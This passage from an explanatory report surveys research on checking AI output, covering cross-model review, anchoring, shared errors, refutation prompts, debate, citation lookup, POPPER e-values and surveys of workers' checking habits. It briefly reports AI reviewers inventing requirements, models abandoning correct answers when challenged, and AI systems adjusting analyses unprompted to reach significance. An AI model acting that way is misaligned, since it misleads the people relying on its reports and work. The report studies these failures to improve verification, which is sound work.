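When the reviewer received its own earlier answer alongside the generator's in a third call, it recovered many of its right answers but also returned to many of its wrong ones. When only the generator had been right, the final answer was right 53% to 60% of the time, depending on the order of the two answers, compared with 86% after ordinary review.

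The models in these experiments had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests ran without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B alone answered 482 of 500 maths questions correctly, up from 414. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers, it rarely adopted the weaker model's errors, and it kept 93% of its right answers on questions Llama had got wrong, up from 77%. It still followed the stronger Qwen3-32B. It lost 21 right answers when reviewing that model, and in 14 of those cases it switched to Qwen3-32B's wrong answer. With either model, accuracy after review was about 3 percentage points lower than when Qwen3-8B worked alone.

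When both models used extended reasoning, they solved 96% to 98% of the questions on their own, so a reviewer had almost no errors to correct. Testing whether anchoring persists between strong reasoning models would require harder questions.

### Choosing between independent answers

A second model can correctly answer some questions that the first gets wrong. In an average pair, picking the right answer whenever either model gave it would have scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the stronger model alone. Review lost most of this potential gain because the reviewer's answer drifted towards the generator's.

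Zhang and Shrestha compared review with a selector, a small program that picks one of two answers written independently. The selector uses features such as the answers' length, whether they agree, and the probability each model assigned to the words it wrote, without reading the answers for meaning. It was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, 4.2 points more than review by the stronger model, and 2.7 points more than review by the weaker one.

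Choosing worked better because neither model had seen the other's answer, so anchoring couldn't remove a right answer before the selector chose. The selector also can't introduce an error when both models are right. However, it can't correctly answer a question that both got wrong, which a reviewer occasionally did.

The selector was also cheaper than review. The researchers estimate that its computing cost was 1.9 times that of the stronger model alone, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 times for review, partly because the reviewer has to read the generator's whole answer. Still, a gain of 1.2 points is small for almost double the cost.

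The selector has to learn from questions with known answers, and the researchers trained a separate one for each pair. Choosing the answer whose words the model had rated more probable required no such questions, but scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. A user without test questions would therefore do better to rely on one good model, although identifying the better model also takes test questions. A commercial judging model that read both answers did best, scoring 4.1 points above the stronger model.

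Huang and colleagues had found a similar advantage for independent answers. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated maths problems reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Coding agents from 2026

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer received the problem and the draft program but couldn't run code. It returned a final program, which hidden tests graded.

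| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it fixed 26 and broke 5. The pair scored 18.1 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone, but solved two fewer problems than Claude alone and cost about twice as much per problem. No combination beat Claude alone, which agrees with the main finding from the smaller models.

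GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs considerably. Xiang and colleagues call this self-review, but the reviewer received only the problem and the draft, which this report calls fresh-session review. They suggest that Claude checks more while it writes, which leaves less to find afterwards. On average, Claude took 86 seconds per problem and GPT-5.5 took 39.

Some of the improvement may come from fixing formatting rather than finding errors in the code. In at least one case, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading a solution. A developer could do the same with a few lines of code, without paying for a second model. Xiang and colleagues inspected only selected cases, so the number of such fixes is unknown.

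GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. The reviewer moved away from a right answer too readily, which is the opposite of anchoring. It had been asked to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and to return a complete program every time, which may have contributed. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether any change is necessary.

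The drop from 91.4% to 82.8% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The experiment covered one pair of models and short, self-contained programs. A reviewer that could run tests might well do better.

### Reviewers that list errors

A reviewer that only lists errors can't make the output worse by itself. Song tested this kind of review in 900 sessions, using the same 30 pieces of code and text in ten review conditions. According to his logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and planted 150 errors in it. It was also the reviewer in four of the conditions, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the reviewers in the other six.

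Single reviews had similar F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. GPT-5.4 given the original request scored 32.3%, fresh-session review 28.6%, self-review 27.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash given the request 24.0%. Of the nine other conditions, only a second round of self-review differed significantly from fresh-session review, scoring lower, at 21.7%.

Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. One fresh-session review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews together found 64 (42.7%), and the difference between the pairs was statistically significant.

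However, the single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors, as many as the two fresh-session reviews together. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model from the generator. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two errors that the mixed pair had missed, raising the total from 85 to 87.

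The results also varied from run to run. The three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best one. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and fresh-session pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pairs always found more errors, but how many more is uncertain.

Finding more errors also means reading more false alarms. Reviewer models from other companies made about 2.6 comments that matched no planted error for every comment that matched one. Some of the unmatched comments may have been valid, but others seem to have come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Song counted 136 comments claiming that a feature or tool associated with the generator didn't exist.

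The study is a single-author preprint that has not been formally peer reviewed. Nobody checked by hand whether the automatic matcher had credited the right comments, and the same-model reviews can't be compared with the model's original output because only transcribed records survive. Language may also have biased the main comparison. The material was in Korean and the matcher looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. If the matcher missed valid comments in those reviews, the benefit of adding GPT-5.4 would look larger than it was.

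Song tested the finding on another dataset by reanalysing published results in which models from early 2024 judged whether whole responses contained errors. The mixed pair detected 0.5 percentage points more faulty responses than two reviews by the same model, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This does not refute the original result, because the models and task were too different, but the 14-point advantage has not been replicated.

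### Errors that models share

In the main comparison, the fresh-session and GPT-5.4 reviews missed 65 of the same errors, out of 150. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. Their misses correlated at about 0.31, by the formula for two reviewers given earlier.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

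Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but models from different companies did so too. Accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even after the researchers accounted for company and other features. Mislabelled questions could explain part of this, because two good models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error.

Shared errors are dangerous in review because the reviewer's agreement looks like confirmation. Suppose a generator gives 100 wrong answers, and the reviewer, working alone, would also get 60 of those questions wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 60 questions, the reviewer would agree with 36 of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader,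 particularly those from the same company.

Zhang and Shrestha's results make it possible to separate such shared failures from anchoring. Of every 100 questions the generator got wrong, a stronger reviewer would have solved about 36 alone. After reading the wrong answer, it failed on about 20 of those 36 but solved 6 others, so it corrected about 22. Most of the uncorrected errors were on questions the reviewer couldn't solve alone either. Hiding the generator's answer would prevent anchoring but wouldn't help with those questions.

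### Preference for a model's own text

Developers sometimes choose a different model as reviewer because they expect a model to favour its own writing. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly.

Part of judging models' apparent bias toward their own answers comes from questions they can't answer. A model that got a question wrong may choose its own answer over a right one because it prefers its own text, or because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the model's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The model shows self-preference only if it picks its own wrong answer more often than the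 other model's.

When the experiments of four earlier papers were repeated with this comparison, only about half of the results remained statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being the better choice, but it rated other models' wrong answers 7.6 points higher. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. Self-preference therefore exists in some models, but earlier studies exaggerated it.

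The third-call experiment has the same problem. Reviewers often went back to their own wrong answers, but they may have either preferred their own text or found the same faulty reasoning convincing again.

### Final answers and lists of errors

Zhang and Shrestha found that review seldom improved on the stronger model, while Song found that a second model uncovered many more errors. Much of the difference comes from what they counted. Song counted an error as found if it appeared on either reviewer's list, so a second list could not lower the total. The nearest equivalent in Zhang and Shrestha's experiment is the share of questions that at least one of the two models answered correctly, which was also well above the stronger model's score.

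Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers had to turn two models' work into one final answer, and they lost right answers in the process. In Song's experiment, nobody had to decide which comments were right or edit the text. The 56.7% is therefore the most a user could correct from the two lists, and she would reach it only if she recognised every valid comment among the false alarms.

Both studies found that the reviewer's ability matters a great deal. The analyst should therefore start with the best model she can use, and expect little from a much weaker second one. If she uses two, the evidence favours having them work separately. To check the revenue figure, she could ask a second model to find it in the accounts without showing it the draft. If one model reports €42 million and the other €24 million, she knows to check that figure herself, although models that agree could still have made the same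 error.

That method doesn't help with omissions such as the missing lawsuit. To find those, she needs a reviewer that compares the draft with the accounts and lists what is missing. Neither Song nor Zhang and Shrestha gave their reviewers such source documents, so their results may understate what a reviewer with the accounts could find.

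## Methods that ask a reviewer to prove an output wrong

A reviewer who asks whether an output is right tends to look for support, and a wrong output often has some. To disconfirm the output, the reviewer asks instead what would show that it was wrong. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent checks the amount and the guest list, and both support the split. But one guest cancelled by message, and the agent would discover this only by looking for reasons why the list might be wrong.

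In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guessed "even numbers" and tried 8, 10, 12 would learn little, because that set fits both the guess and the rule. Trying 1, 2, 7 would show that the guess is wrong, because that set fits the rule but not the guess.

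In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave puzzles of this kind to eight language models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. Every model proposed more sets that fitted its current guess than sets that violated it. In the runs with extended reasoning, instructions to try opposites, or to describe the rule and its complement together, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the runs without it, the published results average about 19% both with and without the instructions.

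Reviewing models are also biased towards accepting outputs. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images and were far more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found the same bias when the reviewer and the agent under review came from different model families.

A bias towards answering "yes" doesn't explain this. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested nearly 38,000 question variations and found that the models leaned towards "no" in English. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that this lean often grows when a user disputes the model's answer. Changing "Is this right?" to "Is this wrong?" could therefore change the verdict without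 making the reviewer examine anything new.

### A paragraph with two errors

Suppose the analyst's AI system writes:

> Revenue came to €26 million: €11 million from software, €8 million from services and €5 million from training. Companies with this mix lose only 8% of their customers a year (Hartmann and Lee, 2021).

The three amounts match the accounts, but they add up to €24 million. The paper by Hartmann and Lee doesn't exist.

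| Method | Evidence it adds | Wrong sum | False citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to refute | None | Probably caught | At most a suspicion |
| Debate between models | None, unless they have sources | Probably caught | At most a suspicion |
| Separate solution | A second answer, based on the accounts if the model has them | Caught | Missed |
| Claim-by-claim lookup | The accounts and bibliographic databases | Caught if the accounts print the total | Caught |
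| Running code | The result of the calculation | Caught | Missed, unless the code searches a database |

Telling a second model to refute an output, or having models debate it without sources, only adds more opinions. Looking up facts and running code add evidence that doesn't depend on what a model generates.

### Instructions to refute

A refutation prompt tells the reviewer to look for errors instead of judging the output as a whole. The prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) asks for every concrete, checkable error and suggests kinds to look for, such as conclusions that don't follow from the reasoning.

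Prompts of this kind can help models find more errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two open models reviewed manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. A prompt focused on verification raised the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%, but the models still missed almost four fifths of the errors.

The prompts can also produce more false objections. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared three prompts for finding faults in written reasoning. Compared with a general prompt, one that listed the types of error raised the share of omissions found by 48 percentage points, with no more false alarms. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised that share by another 11 points, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made the model worse at finding contradictions. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 reports had an omission, the narrower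 prompt would find 5 or 6 more of them and wrongly flag 285 more sound reports. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned to find errors led small models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

Some false objections come from requirements that nobody set. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 frequently treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory. Reviewers also make false objections to technical passages. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), leading AI systems reviewed scientific papers without planted errors. A panel judged 30% of their objections to mathematics false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers, but only 3% of their general objections.

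A false objection does harm when someone acts on it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems. A reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the solver revised the rejected ones once. When the same model reviewed its answers in a separate call, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones. The solver changed only 3 of those 18, all to wrong answers.

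A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 1 correct answer. It caught fewer errors than the first reviewer but led to more corrections, 12 compared with 9. Its false-rejection rate may be understated, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. He also asked for a verdict rather than a refutation. This small test therefore shows the damage a false rejection can do, but not how often refutation prompts cause one.

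Whether a challenge helps may depend on whether the model redoes the work. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated in writing when a user disputed its answer. With the wordings that prompted recalculation most often, at least 84.6% of the replies that included it ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without writing out any work. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

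Telling the model that it has made a mistake also seems risky. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), telling models they were wrong caused them to abandon correct answers. GPT-4T and GPT-5.2 kept all their correct answers when the prompt criticized their reasoning without saying they were wrong. The test used only 20 correct answers per model, but it still seems wise for a refutation prompt to leave open whether there is an error, and to ask for the calculation or source that proves any error the reviewer reports.

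Such a prompt would probably lead the reviewer to redo the addition in the analyst's paragraph and get €24 million. But a reviewer without access to sources can't check whether Hartmann and Lee wrote the paper. If it flags every reference it doesn't recognise, it will also flag real but obscure papers.

### Debates without a human judge

An assigned devil's advocate has to object even when the output is right, which is dangerous if a model decides whether the objection is correct. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the question in a new session. If it was right, it read its own argument for a wrong option without being told who had written it. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. The researchers switched extended reasoning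 off, so the same models might keep more of their correct answers with it on.

A critic that is free to agree may be more useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model answered coding or logic questions and a weaker one judged whether each answer was right. The judge read either the answerer's defence alone or a debate between the answerer and a critic. The debate raised the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

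The debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique would work as well. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish these conditions firmly.

A model can also drop a correct objection when another model disputes it. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) presents a code-review system in which a critic challenges a reviewer until they agree. In one case, the critic reported a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic withdrew its objection. On 100 real code changes, the pair scored an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer.

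Qiu and Gill then made the reviewer cite code before keeping or dropping a disputed comment, and F1 rose to 0.533. They wrote the new rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other code.

In a debate over the analyst's paragraph, either model could redo the sum. But if they disagreed about whether the paper exists, a judge without a database would have no good way to decide.

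### Solving the task separately

To check the total this way, the analyst gives a second model the accounts and the question, but not the draft, because the draft might anchor its answer. She then puts both answers in the same form, compares them and resolves any difference by checking the accounts.

A program can get the comparison wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, reports that programs comparing mathematical answers with a reference accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. A program might likewise reject "€24 million" because the accounts give "24,000" in thousands. One checker made the opposite mistake and accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

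If the second model has the accounts, it should answer €24 million, which would expose the wrong sum. Without them, its answer would be just another unchecked answer. Comparing answers doesn't help with the citation. A second model asked for research on customer losses would probably name a different paper, but a second careful researcher might too, so the difference wouldn't show that the citation is wrong.

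### Looking up each claim

In a claim-by-claim check, the reviewer splits the output into separate claims, looks each one up, and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. The analyst's paragraph makes six claims: the total, the three amounts, the existence of the paper and the finding attributed to it. The accounts support the three amounts and contradict the total. If the accounts didn't include a total, there would be nothing to compare it with, and a reviewer who checked each number separately could miss the wrong sum.

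The reviewer searches bibliographic databases for the paper's title, authors and year to check that it exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested an automatic lookup by having a model search the web for 225 of the references the lookup had checked. The lookup was right about all 75 references it had confirmed, but 8 of the 75 it had classed as hallucinated were real.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) compared another lookup with manual checks of 100 references. The lookup was right about 97% of the references it marked as existing and 88% of those it marked as fabricated. Its third category, "unresolved", contained both real and invented papers. A lookup that had to label every reference "real" or "fake" would mislabel many of these.

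A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that a reference can go unmatched because of formatting faults or because the main databases don't index the work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) also found that tools make errors when they extract references from a document.

The manual rule in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) is more cautious. A person follows any link or identifier in the reference and searches for the title if those are missing or insufficient. They count the reference as fabricated only if they find no such work, or if at least two key details, such as the title and authors, match no reliable source.

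A cited paper may exist but not support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited legal page supported a statement. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 detected 59.8% of the bad citations in one collection and 82.0% in another, and wrongly flagged 13.1% and 14.4% of the good ones. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) describes some reviewers that mistook shared vocabulary for support and others that rejected scientific claims because the source didn't state every part explicitly.

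### Running tests and code

Adding the three amounts in a spreadsheet gives €24 million, whatever a reviewing model outputs. When a calculation or test can settle a question, it is usually better evidence than another model's assessment.

BlackSwan, a procedure by Oh and colleagues for AI agents that act through code, combines tests with refutation. Before an agent takes an action that changes something, such as making a payment, it writes down what the action should achieve. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong and ties each to a part of the code. It looks for evidence only after the list is written, using steps that change nothing. If the evidence confirms even one suspicion, the procedure blocks the action and the agent drafts another. The list comes first because a model that raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to raise ones that look easy to resolve.

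The researchers tested BlackSwan with Qwen3.5-27B in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. On 417 difficult tasks, the agent completed 58.4% without checks and 84.7% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence in favour of each action, reached 63.5% in these tests and 69.8% in tests by its own developers.

The difference from ACCORD is large, but it may not come entirely from looking for contrary evidence. BlackSwan also makes the agent state what it expects and settle on its suspicions in advance. Suspicions the agent can't test don't block the action, so if it suspected that a paper didn't exist but had no database to search, it would go ahead.

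In mathematics, software can check the objection too. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) has a model propose a counterexample and write a formal proof, which a theorem prover then verifies. An invented objection would fail this verification.

Code that runs without errors can still be the wrong test. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes an AI agent that identified warning signs in its data, still used linear regression, and reached a false conclusion with working code. The analyst's spreadsheet would also give a wrong total if she entered amounts from the wrong year.

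### POPPER and e-values

One calculation can refute a wrong sum, but some claims need statistical evidence. Suppose the draft also says that customers who take a training course renew their contracts more often than others. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests such claims, named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists should try to refute their theories.

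POPPER tries to refute the opposite of the claim, called the null hypothesis. Here, the null hypothesis is that trained customers renew no more often than others. One AI agent derives something that must hold if the null hypothesis is true and designs a test of it. A relevance checker discards tests that don't follow from the null hypothesis, and a second agent runs the rest on data. The draft's claim passes only if the combined evidence against the null hypothesis is strong enough.

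Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts it into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

Huang and colleagues publish a worked run that is consistent with κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5 ÷ √p. An e-value is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the claim when the product reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of passing a false claim. If α is 5%, the product must reach 20.

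Suppose the analyst has records for three separate groups of customers:

| Customers who joined in | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.028 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 0.0031 | 9 | 21.6 |

The product, 3 × 0.8 × 9 = 21.6, passes the threshold of 20, so the claim is accepted at a 5% error rate. The second group weakened the evidence, but the third more than made up for it.

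The threshold can be explained in terms of betting. Each test is like a bet against the null hypothesis, made by someone who starts with €1 and stakes all their money each time. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor ends with at most €1 on average. The chance of ending with €20 or more then can't exceed 5%, because otherwise those wins alone would push the average above €1.

Someone who runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 23% chance of accepting a false claim. POPPER protects against this, but a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to pass on its own.

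The 5% limit holds only if each test follows from the null hypothesis. Testing whether trained customers spend more would break this condition. Large companies might spend more and book more training, even if training were unrelated to renewals. The test could then count against a true null hypothesis.

Each e-value must also average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything seen before. This requires valid p-values and an agent that chooses each test without seeing the data that test will use. POPPER's design agent sees only descriptions of the data, such as column names. The models also must not have learned the data in training, which is hard to verify for public datasets.

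Reusing data can also break the limit. Counting the 2023 result three times would give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and pass the threshold without any new evidence. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that independent e-values can be multiplied and that a weighted average of e-values is also valid. Averaging the three copies instead would give 3.

The decision to stop can depend only on the evidence gathered so far, and the analyst can't drop disappointing results. Leaving out the 0.8 would raise the product from 21.6 to 27. AI systems need firm rules about this. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites research in which AI systems frequently adjusted an analysis, unprompted, to get a significant result.

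Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with a 10% error limit, so its threshold was 10. In three sets of tests, it accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false claims and 58% to 64% of the true ones, so a claim that doesn't pass may still be true. In a small comparison on biological claims, POPPER performed about as well as nine specialists and worked 9.7 times faster.

The error rate depended heavily on the relevance checker and the model. On one set of biological claims, POPPER accepted 8.2% of the false ones when it used both the checker and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It accepted 34% without the checker and 78% with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Misread p-values were the most common cause of the failures the researchers analysed, at 35.9%, and another 17.2% came from tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis.

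The tests with false claims were also fairly easy in one respect. The researchers created those claims by shuffling columns of data, which removes real relationships, so the tests provide little evidence about claims that look true for a misleading reason, like the link between training and spending. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) describes how POPPER could fail in this way by taking a real genetic association as evidence of gene regulation that doesn't exist.

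The limit also applies to one claim at a time. Suppose the analyst tests 100 claims, 80 of them false, with a 5% limit. On average, up to 4 false claims pass. If 4 do pass and POPPER also accepts 12 of the 20 true claims, a quarter of the 16 accepted claims are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to limit that share across many findings.

*E-valuator* (2025) applies a similar sequential test but starts from the opposite assumption, that an agent's work will turn out right. It raises an alarm only when a reviewer's scores provide enough evidence against that assumption. It therefore limits how often good work is stopped, whereas POPPER limits how often a false claim is accepted.

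## Usage records and surveys of checking at work

A method of checking helps only if people use it. Researchers can study whether they do by surveying workers or examining records from chatbots and code repositories. Workers may misremember or overstate how much they check, and the records don't cover what happens outside the software.

### Workers in general

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66% of workers who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure for Australia is 57%, according to the Australian summary (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), where the item reads "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy".

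The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that the study covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, more than 32,000 of them were workers, and 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work. The 66% is therefore probably a share of the roughly 19,000 workers who use AI at work.

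The 66% is also a share of people, not of outputs. It may include both someone who skipped one check in a year and someone who never checks anything. The survey shows that unchecked use is common, but not what proportion of AI output goes unchecked or how much of that output is wrong.

In Australia, 59% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 57% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. If both percentages are of the same group, at least a few people reported such mistakes despite saying they had always evaluated the output.

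For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of tasks they had used generative AI for at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

This agrees with the laboratory finding that people who trust AI more follow more of its wrong answers, but it doesn't show that confident users were careless. They may have been confident because the AI was reliable on that task, in which case less checking could be sensible.

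### Software developers

Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 adult developers who had used AI at work in the past year, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). Sonar says 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

ITPro reported that fewer than half of developers review AI code before committing it, but the survey figure counts only those who always do. The 52% who don't always check would include a developer who checks nine changes out of ten, and 95% of respondents said they spend time reviewing or correcting AI code. The 96% who don't fully trust AI code are also a broad group, which would include someone who expects one error in 1,000 changes. Both answers are consistent with developers checking most changes and skipping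 the trivial ones.

More worryingly, 38% of respondents in Sonar's survey said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, and 61% said AI often produces code that looks right but isn't reliable. In terms of the break-even rule, checking such code takes more effort and is less likely to find the error.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions. A year earlier, Stack Overflow had asked about the accuracy of AI tools in general, and ADTmag (2026) reports that 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it. The 2026 answers are about trust that depends on checking, so comparing the two years can't show whether trust rose. They also don't show how often developers who could verify the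 AI's work did so. Anyone can take part in the survey, and Our World in Data notes that respondents are not a random sample of developers.

IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports on a survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In the survey, 58% said they need more time to review AI output, and 42% said they need more time to correct or rewrite it. Among regular AI users, 73% still felt more efficient overall. Many developers therefore seem to believe that AI saves them more time than checking takes, although they can't account for errors they haven't found.

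### What people type into a chat

Chat records don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 in which users exchanged several messages with Anthropic's model Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 classified whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, such as questioning the model's reasoning. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations.

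The researchers compared conversations that produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, with those that didn't. Anthropic gives these figures:

| User's behaviour | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Iterates and refines | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
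| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

When users were making an artifact, they gave Claude more direction but challenged it less. The amount of back-and-forth doesn't explain this. Across the whole sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with refinement and 3.2% of those without. If refinement were all that mattered, they would have questioned it in about 17.0% of conversations with artifacts and 15.6% of those without, but they actually questioned it less often in conversations with artifacts.

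Anthropic suggests that people may see less reason to question a polished output because it looks finished. Another possibility is that artifacts often involve work in which facts matter less, such as screen design.

Users may also have checked artifacts outside the chat. If the analyst compares the €42 million figure with the company's accounts and then corrects her presentation, the chat contains no sign of a check. The same is true if a programmer copies some code, runs it and finds that it works.

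A small amount of checking outside the chat could reverse the comparison. Suppose that among users who don't check facts in the chat, 10% of those with an artifact and 5% of the others check them elsewhere. Then 15.0% of all users with an artifact would check facts, compared with 13.7% of those without. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe outside checking. The study is good evidence that users question polished outputs less in the chat, but it can't establish that they check them less overall.

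The 8.7% is also an imperfect measure of how diligent users are. Many conversations contain no fact worth checking, and the sample covers only users of Anthropic's own chatbot, who the company says are probably early adopters. A check in the chat may also be weak, for example if the user only asks Claude whether its answer is right.

### Code review after output doubled

Code repositories hold a fuller record because many companies review code in the same system that stores it. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it or approve it before someone merges it into the shared code.

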